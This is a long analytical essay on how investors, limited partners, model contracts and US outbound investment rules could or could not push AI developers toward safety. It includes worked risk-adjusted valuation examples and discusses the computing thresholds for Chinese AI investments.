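Some researchers think investors will push developers towards safety without a pledge or a special clause, simply because they dislike risk. Lauren Wagner and Gaurab Bansal of Responsible Innovation Labs offered a version of this argument when they told Fortune that investors and buyers would avoid a start-up that couldn't guarantee responsible use of AI. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, set it out formally. They value an investment as

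risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results spread around that average. λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty, and it is zero for someone who cares only about the average.

Suppose a fund can pay $100 million for 10% of either of two developers. The careful one tests its models thoroughly and grows steadily. The careless one might grow faster, but a scandal or lawsuit might also ruin it. Each is equally likely to do well or badly, and the figures show the value of the fund's stake in millions of dollars.

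| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | 300 | 400 |
| Bad result | 100 | 40 |
| Expected return | 200 | 220 |
| Standard deviation | 100 | 180 |
| Risk-adjusted value if λ = 0.5 | 150 | 130 |
| Risk-adjusted value if λ = 0.1 | 190 | 202 |

A fund with a λ of 0.5 values the careful developer $20 million more than the careless one, even though the careless one has the higher expected return. The fund could reward the careful developer for its tests by adding part of that $20 million to the price it pays. Tomei and colleagues expect competitors to notice such rewards and copy the safer practices.

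The preference reverses when λ falls below 0.25. Tomei and colleagues observe that λ is low when investors are excited about AI, so the effect they hope for is weakest during a boom, when developers raise the most money and grow fastest.

Secrecy can move λ too. In a second formula, Tomei and colleagues let it rise or fall exponentially as the gap grows between what a company knows and what its investors know:

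λ = λ₀ × e^(s × I)

Here λ₀ is the investor's risk aversion when it has full information, I is the size of the information gap, and s is how the investor reacts to that gap. s is positive for a cautious investor who assumes the worst and negative for an overconfident one who ignores what it can't see. Suppose λ₀ is 0.5 and I is 2. If s is −0.5, λ falls to about 0.18 and the fund in the example switches to the careless developer. If s is +0.5, λ rises to about 1.36 and the fund favours the careful developer even more strongly.

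Tomei and colleagues want developers to publish standard figures that investors can compare, such as how much computing power they use for safety work each quarter and the results of test attacks on their own models. They warn that vague measures would encourage "safety washing", as vague environmental measures encouraged greenwashing. Better figures would help investors who already want to avoid risk, but would not give them a reason to care about losses that fall on other people.

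### Harm that the investor does not pay for

Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that their E(X), the investor's private return, leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone adds it. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

To see how large the gap may be, suppose the careful developer from the example could skip a safety test. Skipping it would add $10 million to the value of the fund's stake in both the good and the bad result, but it would also create a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage to other people and makes the company worthless.

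The fund's expected return becomes 99% of $210 million, or $207.9 million. The standard deviation rises only from $100 million to about $101.7 million, because a rare event hardly changes it. With a λ of 0.5, the risk-adjusted value is about $157 million, compared with $150 million if the developer runs the test. A risk-averse fund would still want the developer to skip the test, which would raise the fund's risk-adjusted value by about $7 million and cost everyone else an expected $500 million.

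Making the developer liable for the accident would not change this result, because the calculation already assumes the fund loses its whole stake. Shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts, so the fund loses the same amount whether the damage is $5 billion or $50 billion.

The fund's choice would change if the developer had to pay for the risk in advance. If a law required the developer to insure the full $50 billion before releasing an untested model, a fair premium would be at least $500 million, and the fund would bear a tenth of that through its shares. The risk-adjusted value of skipping the test would then drop to about $108 million, and the fund would want the test. Tomei and colleagues discuss insurance as another way for markets to govern AI, and suggest that catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme losses to investors, could support it. But insurers have trouble judging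 the risks of systems that nobody fully understands, and a developer is unlikely to buy that much cover unless a government or customer requires it.

Tomei and colleagues use the oil company BP as an example of investors forcing a company to manage risk better. After its Deepwater Horizon well spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and settlements, and its market value fell by $105 billion. Investors then demanded fuller disclosure. The case partly supports the theory, because BP had to pay for much of the damage and its shareholders lost money. However, the investors' pressure came after the spill, and such pressure would be little use after an AI accident too large for the developer to survive.

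### How the theory compares with actual deals

Founders have been gaining more control in the AI deals that investors compete for most. Goodwin reported in 2026 that founders in these deals were obtaining a majority of board seats, or seats with extra votes, and often ten votes for each of their own shares. Their board rights can continue after they stop running the company. Founders used to bargain for one or two such terms, but now more often ask for several together. If investors were pricing in the danger of AI models, the developers that took the most risk should instead have to accept lower valuations or stricter terms.

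Investors' vetoes have also narrowed. Some investors can block a sale of the company only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their money. A safety veto with a similar limit would not apply at the companies whose models were selling best, because their investors would stand to do well.

Goodwin also describes deals that combine two funding rounds in one closing and fix a higher price for the second round in advance. Investors can normally ask for new terms when a company needs more money, but in a combined deal they agree to the second round before they know what the developer's next model can do.

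A fund that worries about risk may still accept these terms because another fund would, so the terms don't prove that investors are indifferent. But the theory requires investors to both worry about risk and be able to act on it, and these deals don't let them act.

Investors do respond to risk when it threatens their own money, as they did when they got OpenAI to lower its valuation in late 2026. Orrick recalls that investors struggled to price the first wave of AI deals, and that some asked for complicated price adjustments and layered liquidation preferences. A liquidation preference lets an investor take its money back before other shareholders receive anything from a sale. In the example, it would raise what the fund receives from the careless developer in the bad outcome from $40 million to $100 million, at the expense of the founders and staff. At a λ of 0.5, the investment's risk-adjusted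 value would rise from $130 million to $175 million, compared with $150 million for the careful developer. The fund would then prefer the careless developer, because the term protects the fund's money without making the developer any safer.

Founders rarely get such terms outside the most contested deals, so funds can most easily ask for safety conditions at less sought-after companies. Many of these companies build products on other developers' models and do not train powerful ones themselves. Goodwin warns that terms from famous deals tend to spread as founders cite them as precedents, so asking for safety conditions may become harder at these companies too.

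### A safety clause in the model contracts

Funds could use the NVCA's model contracts to make it easier to request guarantees about dangerous AI models. At present, an investor who wants such a guarantee has to draft it and explain to the founder why no other investor has requested one. If the NVCA included it as an option, the founder would instead have to explain why it should be removed. The generative AI clause spread in roughly this way. Day Pitney predicted in 2024 that investors would ask for it increasingly often, and by 2026 Orrick was telling founders that AI warranties were "no longer optional".

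The new guarantee could be short:

> The Disclosure Schedule lists every test in the past twelve months in which a Company model exceeded a limit in the Company's own safety policy, and states whether the Company then released that model.

A careful developer could sign this with almost no burden, while a careless one would have to reveal its record or risk liability for a false statement. Signing would not stop a release, and a developer with a lax policy would have little to list. But it would give investors information they could use in negotiating a covenant, and they could also learn something from a developer's refusal to sign. On its *Model Legal Documents* page, NVCA invites users to send suggestions to the board of lawyers that revises the contracts and meets about once a year.

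## Limited partners: why the suppliers of the money control so little

Venture funds might ask developers to accept safety conditions more often if their limited partners, such as pension funds, endowments and state investment banks, insisted on it. Some of these institutions worry about AI and have begun to question fund managers about it. Limited partners accept a passive role when they join a fund, though, so for most of its life they can make requests of the manager but require very little.

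### The Project Liberty dialogue

Starting in 2024, Project Liberty Institute, a non-profit that wants people to have more control over their data, talked about responsible AI with more than 50 institutional investors in the European Union, Britain, the United States and Canada. Its partners in this work were VentureESG, a network for responsible venture investing, and the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*, an article by two VentureESG researchers, names the European Investment Fund and the French state investment bank Bpifrance among the institutions they spoke to.

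The organisers published the results in February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. Fehlinger (2025), in *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI*, reported that 75% of the limited partners surveyed saw a significant long-term investment risk in ignoring the harmful side effects of data and AI. Only 19% thought they had enough in-house expertise to develop an approach to the problem, compared with 75% for environmental, social and governance (ESG) questions in general. One European state investor said that "we simply don't really understand yet what good looks like". The percentages are rough, since they are consistent with a survey of just 16 institutions.

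Of these institutions, 88% were interested in a set of questions about data and AI to put to venture funds, and 75% were interested in training. The published results don't mention any institution asking for a veto over investments, or asking managers to make developers accept safety tests. ImpactAlpha reports that limited partners tended to rely on their fund managers' knowledge of AI, while recognising that they could not properly evaluate those managers.

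The organisers then turned to the venture firms. In December 2025 they released the first version of a list of questions for firms to ask before investing (Project Liberty Institute, *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI*, 2025). By March 2026 they had reached more than 80 limited partners with over $6 trillion in assets, according to Fehlinger's *Pioneering VC Survey* (2026).

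In a survey of 56 venture investors, 73% believed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good", according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. UK Private Capital (2026) noted that fewer than half included responsible AI in their checks before investing. The organisers sent the survey to networks of firms already interested in responsible investing, so other venture firms probably do less.

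The limited partners' questions have had some effect. About half of the venture investors expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised a fund, and American limited partners had started asking directly about AI risk without using the politically awkward term ESG. The dialogue's published results include no case of a fund turning down a developer or obtaining a safety condition from one.

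The dialogue was also mostly about other dangers. The VentureESG researchers listed bias, data licensing, privacy, misinformation and false answers as the risks to address. Their question list emphasizes whether a start-up depends too heavily on another company's model. Those questions suit companies that build products with AI better than they suit developers of the most powerful models.

### What Delaware law lets a limited partner do

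Many American venture funds are Delaware limited partnerships. The general partner is liable for the fund's debts, while a limited partner can normally lose only the money it has agreed to invest. Under Delaware Code's *Limited Partnerships*, a limited partner can lose this protection if it "participates in the control of the business". Even then, it is liable only to people who did business with the fund and reasonably believed, because of the limited partner's own conduct, that it was a general partner. To be liable to a lender, for example, a pension fund would have to give the lender the impression that it ran the venture fund.

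The law also has generous *safe harbours*, which are activities that do not count as control. Among other things, a limited partner may safely

- advise the general partner on any matter, or cause it to act or not to act;
- serve on a committee of the fund;
- vote on the fund's investments or on the removal of the general partner;
- sit on the board of a company in which the fund has invested.

A pension fund could therefore press its manager to demand a safety test, or even veto an investment in a developer, without becoming liable for the investment fund's debts.

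Limited partners have little control mainly because the safe harbours don't give them any powers. A limited partner can vote only where the statute or an agreement provides for a vote, or where the general partner chooses to hold one. The partnership agreement may give limited partners no votes. A pension fund that wants a say over AI investments has to negotiate for it, and its best chance is before it joins the partnership. Some institutions also have a reason to remain passive, such as the exception for certain limited partners in the US outbound investment rules.

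### Ten years with one contract

The Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA) publishes a model partnership agreement for investors to propose to fund managers. Its terms are probably better than those most limited partners get, since the law firm Dechert, in *The ILPA Model LPA*, advised managers to consider pushing back against it. Yet even the ILPA (2020) version bars limited partners from taking any part in management.

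A limited partner promises a total sum, called its *commitment*, and pays it in instalments. Under the ILPA model, the manager must give at least ten business days' notice of each payment and name the company it wants to buy into. The limited partner must then pay, and it cannot cancel its commitment unless the agreement or its side letter allows it. Delaware law lets the fund punish a partner that defaults, for example by taking away its stake.

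*LP Co-Investments in US VC* (Gao and Wilkins, 2026) gives ten years as the standard life of a venture fund, to which managers commonly add two one-year extensions. It also reports that the median AI start-up was raising money every 1.3 years by early 2026. At that pace, a developer could negotiate new terms in seven funding rounds over ten years, while the pension fund would still have the contract it signed at the start.

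A limited partner that wants to leave early can try to sell its stake. Harvard and Yale sold private equity holdings in 2025, though they described the sales as ordinary portfolio management. The buyer normally takes over any payments still due, so the sale doesn't reduce the money available to developers.

Larger limited partners often get a seat on the fund's *advisory committee*. The committee reviews conflicts of interest, such as a plan to buy shares from another fund run by the same manager, but it does not choose investments. A member could raise a developer's safety record at a meeting, but the manager could ignore it.

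The committee may be more useful when a manager also does business with a developer. Foley reported in May 2026 that Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs had joined a $1.5 billion venture with Anthropic to bring Claude into mid-sized companies, starting with those the investors already owned. OpenAI had a similar venture of roughly $10 billion with TPG, Brookfield, Bain and others. A manager that profits from such a venture has an extra reason not to annoy the developer with safety demands, and limited partners could ask how it handles that conflict.

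Limited partners can sometimes remove the general partner. The ILPA model's grounds for removal include fraud, wilful misconduct and gross negligence, none of which would normally cover buying shares in a careless developer that had broken no law. Many funds also allow removal without fault, but usually only by a large majority. Even for a simple majority, a pension fund with 5% of the commitments would need the support of partners with more than another 45%. The new manager would inherit the same shares and contractual rights, and so would have no more power over the developer than the old one.

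### A 0.1% interest and no vote

Suppose a pension fund supplies 5% of a $1 billion venture fund, and the venture fund pays $100 million for 2% of a developer. The pension fund's share of the developer is

5% × 2% = 0.1%

which is worth $5 million. If the developer doubles in value, the pension fund gains another $5 million before fees.

The pension fund has no vote at the developer, even though it indirectly holds a 0.1% stake. The general partner casts all the votes attached to the venture fund's 2% stake, including those on shares that the pension fund's money paid for. The pension fund is also not a party to the investment contract and cannot enforce a covenant in it. Twenty pension funds of the same size could supply the venture fund's entire $1 billion and still have no vote.

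The pension fund therefore has to persuade the manager, who, with a 2% stake, then has to persuade the developer. ILPA's *Engaging Venture Capital GPs on ESG* (2023) acknowledges that venture firms may have little influence over companies in which they hold minority stakes. It also says some firms fear that ESG checks could delay them when they are competing for a deal.

### Opting out of one investment

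A pension fund can ask for special terms in a *side letter*. The law firm Cooley defines this as a separate written agreement that changes or adds to an investment fund's main contract for one limited partner. Side letters are common in venture funds and often deal with an institution's tax or regulatory position. They can also contain an *excuse right*, which lets the limited partner stay out of a particular investment.

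The ILPA model lets a limited partner be excused from an investment that would break its own written policy, and a footnote gives ESG policies as an example. The policy must still be in force, and the general partner must have agreed in writing, by the time the limited partner joined, that a breach would harm the limited partner enough to justify an excuse. So a pension fund cannot get out of an investment by writing a policy against unsafe AI after it hears that a developer has failed a test.

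The developer still gets its money when a limited partner uses this right, because under the ILPA model the other limited partners cover the new investment in proportion to their remaining commitments. The table applies this rule to the $100 million purchase above, assuming the fund has spent nothing yet and leaving out fees and the general partner's own contribution.

| Share of commitments that opts out | Payment by a remaining partner that committed $100 million | Amount the developer receives |
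|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $100 million |
| 5% (the pension fund alone) | $10.5 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $100 million |
| 90% | $100 million | $100 million |

The other partners could still pay the full price unless more than 90% opted out. The manager would probably shrink the investment well before that, because few partners want all their money in one company, but the developer could then seek the rest of the money elsewhere. The pension fund's $5 million also stays in the investment fund's pool of undrawn money, and the manager can call on it to buy shares in a rival developer.

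A side letter could achieve more if it applied to the manager's negotiations instead of the pension fund's own payment. For example:

> Before the Fund leads an investment in a company that trains general-purpose AI models, the General Partner shall ask the company for the safety covenant in Schedule 1. If the Fund invests without that covenant, the General Partner shall explain why to the Investor within 30 days.

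A manager could accept this term without giving up any deal, and the pension fund would learn which developers had refused. Other limited partners might then obtain the same term, because many side letters have a "most favoured nation" clause, which lets one investor claim benefits granted to another. The Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed investor network, already encourages similar requests. Its questionnaire for venture managers includes questions about whether they will put responsible investment commitments in side letters, such as a right to hear about ESG incidents, and whether they avoid any technologies.

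### What limited partners can find out

Delaware law entitles a limited partner to information about the fund's business and finances if it has a purpose related to its investment. The partner can go to court if the manager refuses. But the manager may withhold trade secrets, anything it believes in good faith could damage the fund, and anything it has promised a third party it will keep confidential. The partnership agreement can narrow the right further.

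The developer can often withhold a dangerous test result from the venture fund as a trade secret. If the fund does see the result, a confidentiality agreement with the developer will usually stop it from telling its limited partners.

In August 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to give investors in private funds more information. Its new rules called for quarterly statements on fees and performance, audits, and written disclosure of any special terms that a manager gave to particular investors. The SEC estimated that the rules would cost $5.4 billion. Six industry groups, including the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), sued the SEC.

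A federal appeals court struck down all the rules on 5 June 2024. In *National Association of Private Fund Managers versus Securities and Exchange Commission*, Engelhardt (2024) wrote for the court that one of the two legal provisions behind the rules protects retail customers and does not cover investors in private funds. The other lets the SEC prevent fraud, but only after it defines the fraudulent practices, which the court found it had largely failed to do. The court also observed that private fund investors are often sophisticated and negotiate their terms vigorously.

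The ILPA's chief executive responded that the Fifth Circuit's decision created "actual and meaningful risks" for the public employees whose pensions are invested in private funds, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC Private Fund Advisers Rule*.

The rules covered the funds' finances and terms, so they would have revealed little about AI models. But losing the rule on special terms may matter for safety. Under that rule, if one pension fund had obtained a side letter about AI, the manager would have had to tell the other investors, who could have asked for the same terms. Now they learn of such a letter only if their contracts require disclosure or somebody tells them.

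### Whose losses count

Engelhardt also restated an older rule about a fund manager's *fiduciary duty*, its legal duty to act in its client's interest. Under federal investment adviser law, the client is the fund, not its investors. The manager must attend to the fund's performance but need not consider how an investment affects a pension fund's other holdings.

An AI accident could hurt a pension fund much more than a venture fund. A pension fund might have $500 billion spread across the economy and a 0.1% interest in Anthropic, worth about $965 million at the May 2026 valuation. If an accident lowered the value of all its holdings by 1%, it would lose $5 billion, so it would be better off losing its whole interest in Anthropic. A venture fund with a few dozen start-ups has much less to lose outside the developer, so it has a weaker reason to pay for safety tests.

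Pension trustees have fiduciary duties of their own and generally need a financial reason to give up returns. The risk that an accident would cause losses in the rest of the portfolio could be such a reason, and the 75% of surveyed institutions that saw a long-term investment risk seem to accept a similar argument. The trustees would also have to believe that their request made an accident less likely, which is hard to argue when they hold a 0.1% interest with no vote.

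Limited partners also face a free-rider problem. Li (2026) argues in *Spreading Sunshine in Private Equity* that investors in private funds gather too little information because whoever pays for it cannot keep all the benefit. The same applies to safety. A pension fund that pressed a manager for safety tests would bear the cost and any damage to their relationship, while every other large investor would share in the lower risk.

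### Acting together, or refusing the next fund

Limited partners have changed venture capital before. ILPA's *Impact Investing The State of Market Institutionalization* (2026) reports that fund governance improved and specialist firms began to track performance when institutions with fiduciary duties became more active in venture capital in the 1990s. More recently, seven of Europe's biggest state limited partners worked with VentureESG and the trade association Invest Europe on a common template for ESG reports. The World Economic Forum (2025) expected a large majority of European start-ups to use it that year.

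Institutions could organise a common safety request in the same way. Delaware law entitles a limited partner to a list of the fund's other partners, unless the partnership agreement restricts this. A shared template costs a start-up little to fill in, and may save it money by replacing several others. But a developer that agreed to pause after a failed test might lose billions, so it would resist such a request much harder.

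Limited partners have the most power when a manager comes back to raise its next fund, because they can refuse to commit money. But the managers who matter most for AI can best withstand a refusal. Five large firms, including Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, raised 73.1% of the money that went into US venture funds in the first quarter of 2026. Gao and Wilkins say that such firms have gained a disproportionate share of the top AI companies. If one pension fund stays away, another institution or a foreign state may take its place.

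Some limited partners are reluctant even to raise the subject. Pandian and Dunbar, two private equity specialists at the Principles for Responsible Investment, heard anecdotally that some were afraid to question managers on commercial and ESG issues in case they lost their place in a fund. They point to venture capital's very high returns. An index of US venture funds gained 32% a year over the 25 years to March 2022, against 12% for the Nasdaq Composite. Gao and Wilkins, however, found that over 15 years venture capital's returns were only middling for private markets and its volatility was the highest. Many institutions could leave an average venture fund without much regret, but they are afraid of losing access to the few funds that own the leading developers.

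Newer managers need commitments more urgently than established ones. Since 2022 limited partners have paid about $200 billion more into US venture funds than they have received back, and many have responded by backing only established firms. A newer manager might well sign a safety side letter in return for a commitment, but newer managers can rarely offer access to the largest AI companies. Limited partners can therefore get safety terms most easily from the funds with the least influence over those companies.

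### Investing beside the fund

A limited partner can also *co-invest*, which means buying into a company alongside the general partner with money from outside the fund. It usually pays lower fees on that money, or none. General partners have become more willing to share deals because funding rounds have outgrown their funds. The median US venture deal at Series D or later rose from $100 million in 2025 to $190 million in the first quarter of 2026. Institutions also want to co-invest, because their funds give them only a small stake in companies whose value is rising fast.

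Co-investment gives a limited partner a bigger stake but rarely any control. AI start-ups at that stage had a median pre-money valuation of $4.7 billion. A pension fund that put $50 million into a $190 million round at that valuation would own about 1%, ten times its percentage in the earlier example. Fund managers often pool co-investors' money in a separate vehicle run by the managers, so the general partner still casts the votes. If the pension fund instead buys shares in its own name, it gets about 1% of the votes and can sign the investment contract. It could then ask for a safety covenant that names it and that nobody else can waive.

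According to Gao and Wilkins, a limited partner's access to the most competitive funding rounds depends on the company's approval, the fund manager's allocation and how quickly the limited partner can decide. The most popular AI companies choose investors who bring useful contacts or customers as well as money. An institution that asks for outside tests and a right to halt releases may not be invited to invest.

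Institutions also tend to invest directly where they have the least bargaining power. Li found that when limited partners in private equity invest directly, they favour larger and more mature companies than fund managers do. In early 2026, AI start-ups at the most mature stage sought $0.90 for every dollar that investors had available, while those one stage earlier sought $1.40, so investors could ask for more at the earlier stage.

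In 2012 a change in US law brought many more private equity managers under SEC oversight. Li's main result is that limited partners with the closest ties to those managers then became 28% more likely to commit money to funds and 35% less likely to invest directly, compared with other limited partners. If institutions invest directly partly because they don't trust managers they can't supervise, the 2024 court decision may lead more of them to invest directly.

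Limited partners that gain real influence also attract more official attention. According to Foley, companies that notify US authorities of a merger have had to name limited partners with management rights since February 2025.

An institution has its best opportunity to set a safety condition when it leads a funding round, as the Canadian pension fund PSP planned to do with Cohere. It then needs staff who can draft the condition and judge whether the developer has met it. Four out of five institutions in the Project Liberty survey did not think they knew enough about AI even to set their own policy.

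## The US outbound investment rules, from the 2023 order to the 2026 proposal

US outbound investment rules give American limited partners a legal reason to ask fund managers for a promise about AI. A pension fund or endowment that puts more than $2 million into a foreign fund planning to invest in Chinese technology can protect itself by getting a binding assurance that the fund won't use the investor's money for certain deals. This assurance does not make any developer safer. The government wrote the rules to keep American money and expertise out of technologies that could strengthen China's armed forces and security services.

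### American money in Chinese AI companies

Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found in *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023) that 167 American investors took part in 401 investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of all such deals. These deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in that period. The $40.2 billion includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same rounds, because the data did not show how much each investor had invested.

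In *The CCP's Investors* (2024), the House of Representatives' select committee on China looked at five venture firms: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital China and Walden International. It found that they had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies in critical technologies, including $1.9 billion in AI. The committee linked some of the companies to China's military or to the surveillance of Uyghurs.

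Some members of Congress had wanted to deal with such investments since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). President Joe Biden acted first, with an executive order on 9 August 2023. The order was partly about the "intangible benefits" that come with American investments and help companies succeed, according to U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). A well-known venture firm can introduce a start-up to customers, help it recruit, and make other investors take it seriously. China already had plenty of money, so these benefits were probably harder to replace than the cash. Critics of the safety-minded investors in OpenAI and Anthropic similarly argued that a respected backer helps a developer hire.

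Supporters of the controls also worry about the money itself. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can" (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

### Whom the 2025 rule binds

Treasury published its regulations in November 2024, and they took effect on 2 January 2025. They bind "US persons", which means American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. The regulations place no duties on the Chinese company that receives the money.

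An American investor that controls a foreign company must take all reasonable steps to stop that company from making a banned investment, and must notify Treasury of the company's notifiable investments. An American who works for an independent foreign fund must not knowingly direct a deal that would be banned for an American. The fund can still make the investment if that person stays out of the decision.

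The rule covers purchases of shares, debt that converts into shares, joint ventures, some new business operations and some stakes in foreign investment funds. It covers other loans only if they give the lender something like an owner's rights, such as a share of profits or the right to appoint directors.

The target has to be a covered foreign person. In the simplest case, this is a company that works on a listed semiconductor, quantum or AI technology and is based in China, incorporated there, or at least half owned by Chinese persons. China here includes Hong Kong and Macau. A parent company elsewhere can also qualify if such businesses account for most of its revenue, income or spending.

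Treasury does not approve each deal in advance, so investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is banned. They must make a reasonable and diligent inquiry before investing, and a venture fund that never asks a Chinese start-up how it trained its model can't defend itself by saying it didn't know. If a deal is allowed but must be reported, investors have 30 days after closing to notify Treasury.

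### The computing thresholds

The 2025 rule bans some AI investments and requires notification of others, depending on the system's purpose and how much computation was used to train it. Either criterion alone can trigger a ban or a notification requirement.

| | Ban | Notification |
|---|---|---|
| Computing operations in training | More than 10²⁵, or more than 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10²³ |
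| Use | Designed exclusively or intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Designed for such uses without meeting the test for a ban, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots |

The number of operations in training a language model is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its V3 model in December 2024. According to its technical report, V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

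6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Training DeepSeek's V3 model took 33 times the computing power at which an investor must notify Treasury, but only a third of the level at which investment is banned. If computing power were the only test, an American could have bought part of DeepSeek and told Treasury afterwards. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3, and R1 caused a sharp fall in American technology shares the month the rule took effect.

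Under the thresholds, a Chinese developer could keep American investors by avoiding military and surveillance work and holding its training runs below 10²⁵ operations. This is the closest the rule comes to setting a condition on how a company builds AI. But the rule requires no safety tests, and better training methods let a developer build a more capable model with the same number of operations. The stricter threshold for biological data could discourage some dangerous models, but only at companies that want American money.

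### Two routes for an American endowment

An American venture fund is a US person and has to obey the rule, so an endowment that invests in one normally doesn't have to do anything to comply. That changes when the endowment invests in a foreign fund.

Suppose an American endowment is considering a $500 million investment in a Singapore fund with a non-American manager. The rule does not bind the fund, but it binds the endowment if the endowment knows when it commits its money that the fund will probably invest in Chinese semiconductor, quantum or AI companies, and the fund later makes a deal that the rule would cover for an American. The endowment would then have broken the law if the fund bought into a developer that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and would have to notify Treasury if the developer had passed only the 10²³ threshold.

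The endowment can avoid all this by committing no more than $2 million. The limit applies to the fund's vehicles taken together, so $1.5 million in the main fund and $1 million in a co-investment vehicle would be too much. Below the limit, the endowment has no duty even if the fund buys into a developer that no American could back directly. Its contribution would be small. If the fund bought $50 million of shares, the endowment would supply

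$2 million ÷ $500 million × $50 million = $200,000

In principle, 250 American institutions could each commit $2 million and fill the fund, as long as Treasury did not treat the arrangement as evasion. But few large investors would make so small a commitment. CalPERS committed 200 times as much to Andreessen Horowitz in 2023.

An endowment that wants to invest more can ask for a binding contractual assurance. A side letter might put it like this:

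> The Fund shall not use the Investor's capital to engage in any transaction that would be a prohibited or notifiable transaction under the US outbound investment rules, as amended or replaced, if a United States person engaged in it.

The manager could keep this promise by avoiding all covered deals. More likely, it would excuse the endowment from those deals and collect the money from the other partners, so the Chinese developer would still receive its $50 million.

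The rule also exempts payments that Americans promised before 2 January 2025. Venture funds usually run for ten years or more, so some American money may reach Chinese developers through these commitments well into the 2030s.

The law induces investors to demand this assurance as a covenant. It doesn't require an endowment to ask, but an endowment without the covenant takes a legal risk each time the fund makes a deal. This solves the free-rider problem that discourages limited partners from asking for safety tests, because an institution that fails to ask faces the penalty itself. Every large American institution also needs much the same wording, so a manager who refuses it loses most of them as investors.

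A government could use this method to promote safety, for example by exempting limited partners from a reporting duty if their managers had promised to ask every AI developer for an outside test. The US rules contain nothing like this. A safety version would be harder to draft, because managers can find out where a company has its headquarters more easily than they can judge whether a test was good enough.

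### Shares listed in Hong Kong

The 2025 rule exempts securities publicly traded on an exchange in any country. It also exempts index funds, mutual funds and similar products registered in the United States. According to Wiseman and Tang, the 2026 proposal would not cover stock purchases either.

This exception became more important in January 2026, when two of China's best-known AI developers listed their shares in Hong Kong. Zhipu raised roughly $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million. A year earlier, the US Commerce Department had put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The outbound rule bans an otherwise notifiable deal if the target is on that list. An American venture fund therefore could not have bought a private stake in Zhipu after the rule took effect, but the rule does not stop it from buying Zhipu's shares on the Hong Kong exchange.

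Someone who buys shares on an exchange pays the previous owner, not the company, but the company can benefit later if demand raises its share price. A company worth $10 billion that sells new shares equal to 5% of its existing stock raises $500 million. If American demand has pushed the share price up by 20%, the same number of shares raises $600 million. Early investors can also sell at a higher price and put the money into another start-up.

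The exception applies only while the investor has no more than standard minority shareholder protections. An American fund that bought listed shares in a Chinese developer and negotiated a board seat or a veto over model releases would lose the exception. This limit makes sense if the government mainly fears American help and expertise. But it also means that Americans may own these companies only as passive shareholders, without the kind of rights that could support a safety condition.

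The United States can also restrict purchases of listed shares through a separate blacklist, which bars Americans from buying a company's securities. In December 2021 it blacklisted SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for facial recognition, as the company was about to list in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the offering, excluded American buyers, and raised about $740 million later that month with the help of Chinese state-backed funds. It had hoped for up to $767 million, so losing the American buyers seems to have cost it little.

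### The COINS Act

The 2023 order relied on the president's emergency economic powers, and a later president could have revoked it. Congress gave the programme its own legal basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The law firm Steptoe points out that the Act still leaves the executive branch a lot of freedom over the details.

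Treasury has until 13 March 2027, 450 days from that date, to issue new regulations. The Act extends the rules to four more countries (Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia) and two more technologies (supercomputing and hypersonic systems). Treasury may add other technologies and has proposed biotechnology.

The Act may also make compliance easier. It directs Treasury to set up a confidential process for asking whether a proposed investment would be banned, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Investors who had to judge a start-up's technology and ownership themselves could then get an answer before investing. The Act also lets the president impose sanctions on certain companies with significant operations in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors. Depending on how a president wrote them, these sanctions could cover companies whose shares Americans can now buy on an exchange.

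### A ban that covers any AI system

Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026. It would ban American investment in any covered foreign person that develops a "super intelligence system". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just systems more intelligent than people, and WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) describes the ban as covering any AI system.

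The 2026 proposal would remove the computing thresholds. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes this to the speed of progress, which makes it hard to identify advanced models by any single number. DeepSeek-V3 illustrates this difficulty. The proposal would also extend the definition to agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

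| | Rule in force since January 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| AI companies | Ban or notification, depending on use and computing power | Ban if the company develops any AI system |
| Chinese ties | Location, incorporation or at least 50% ownership | Adds power to direct the company, by contract or otherwise |
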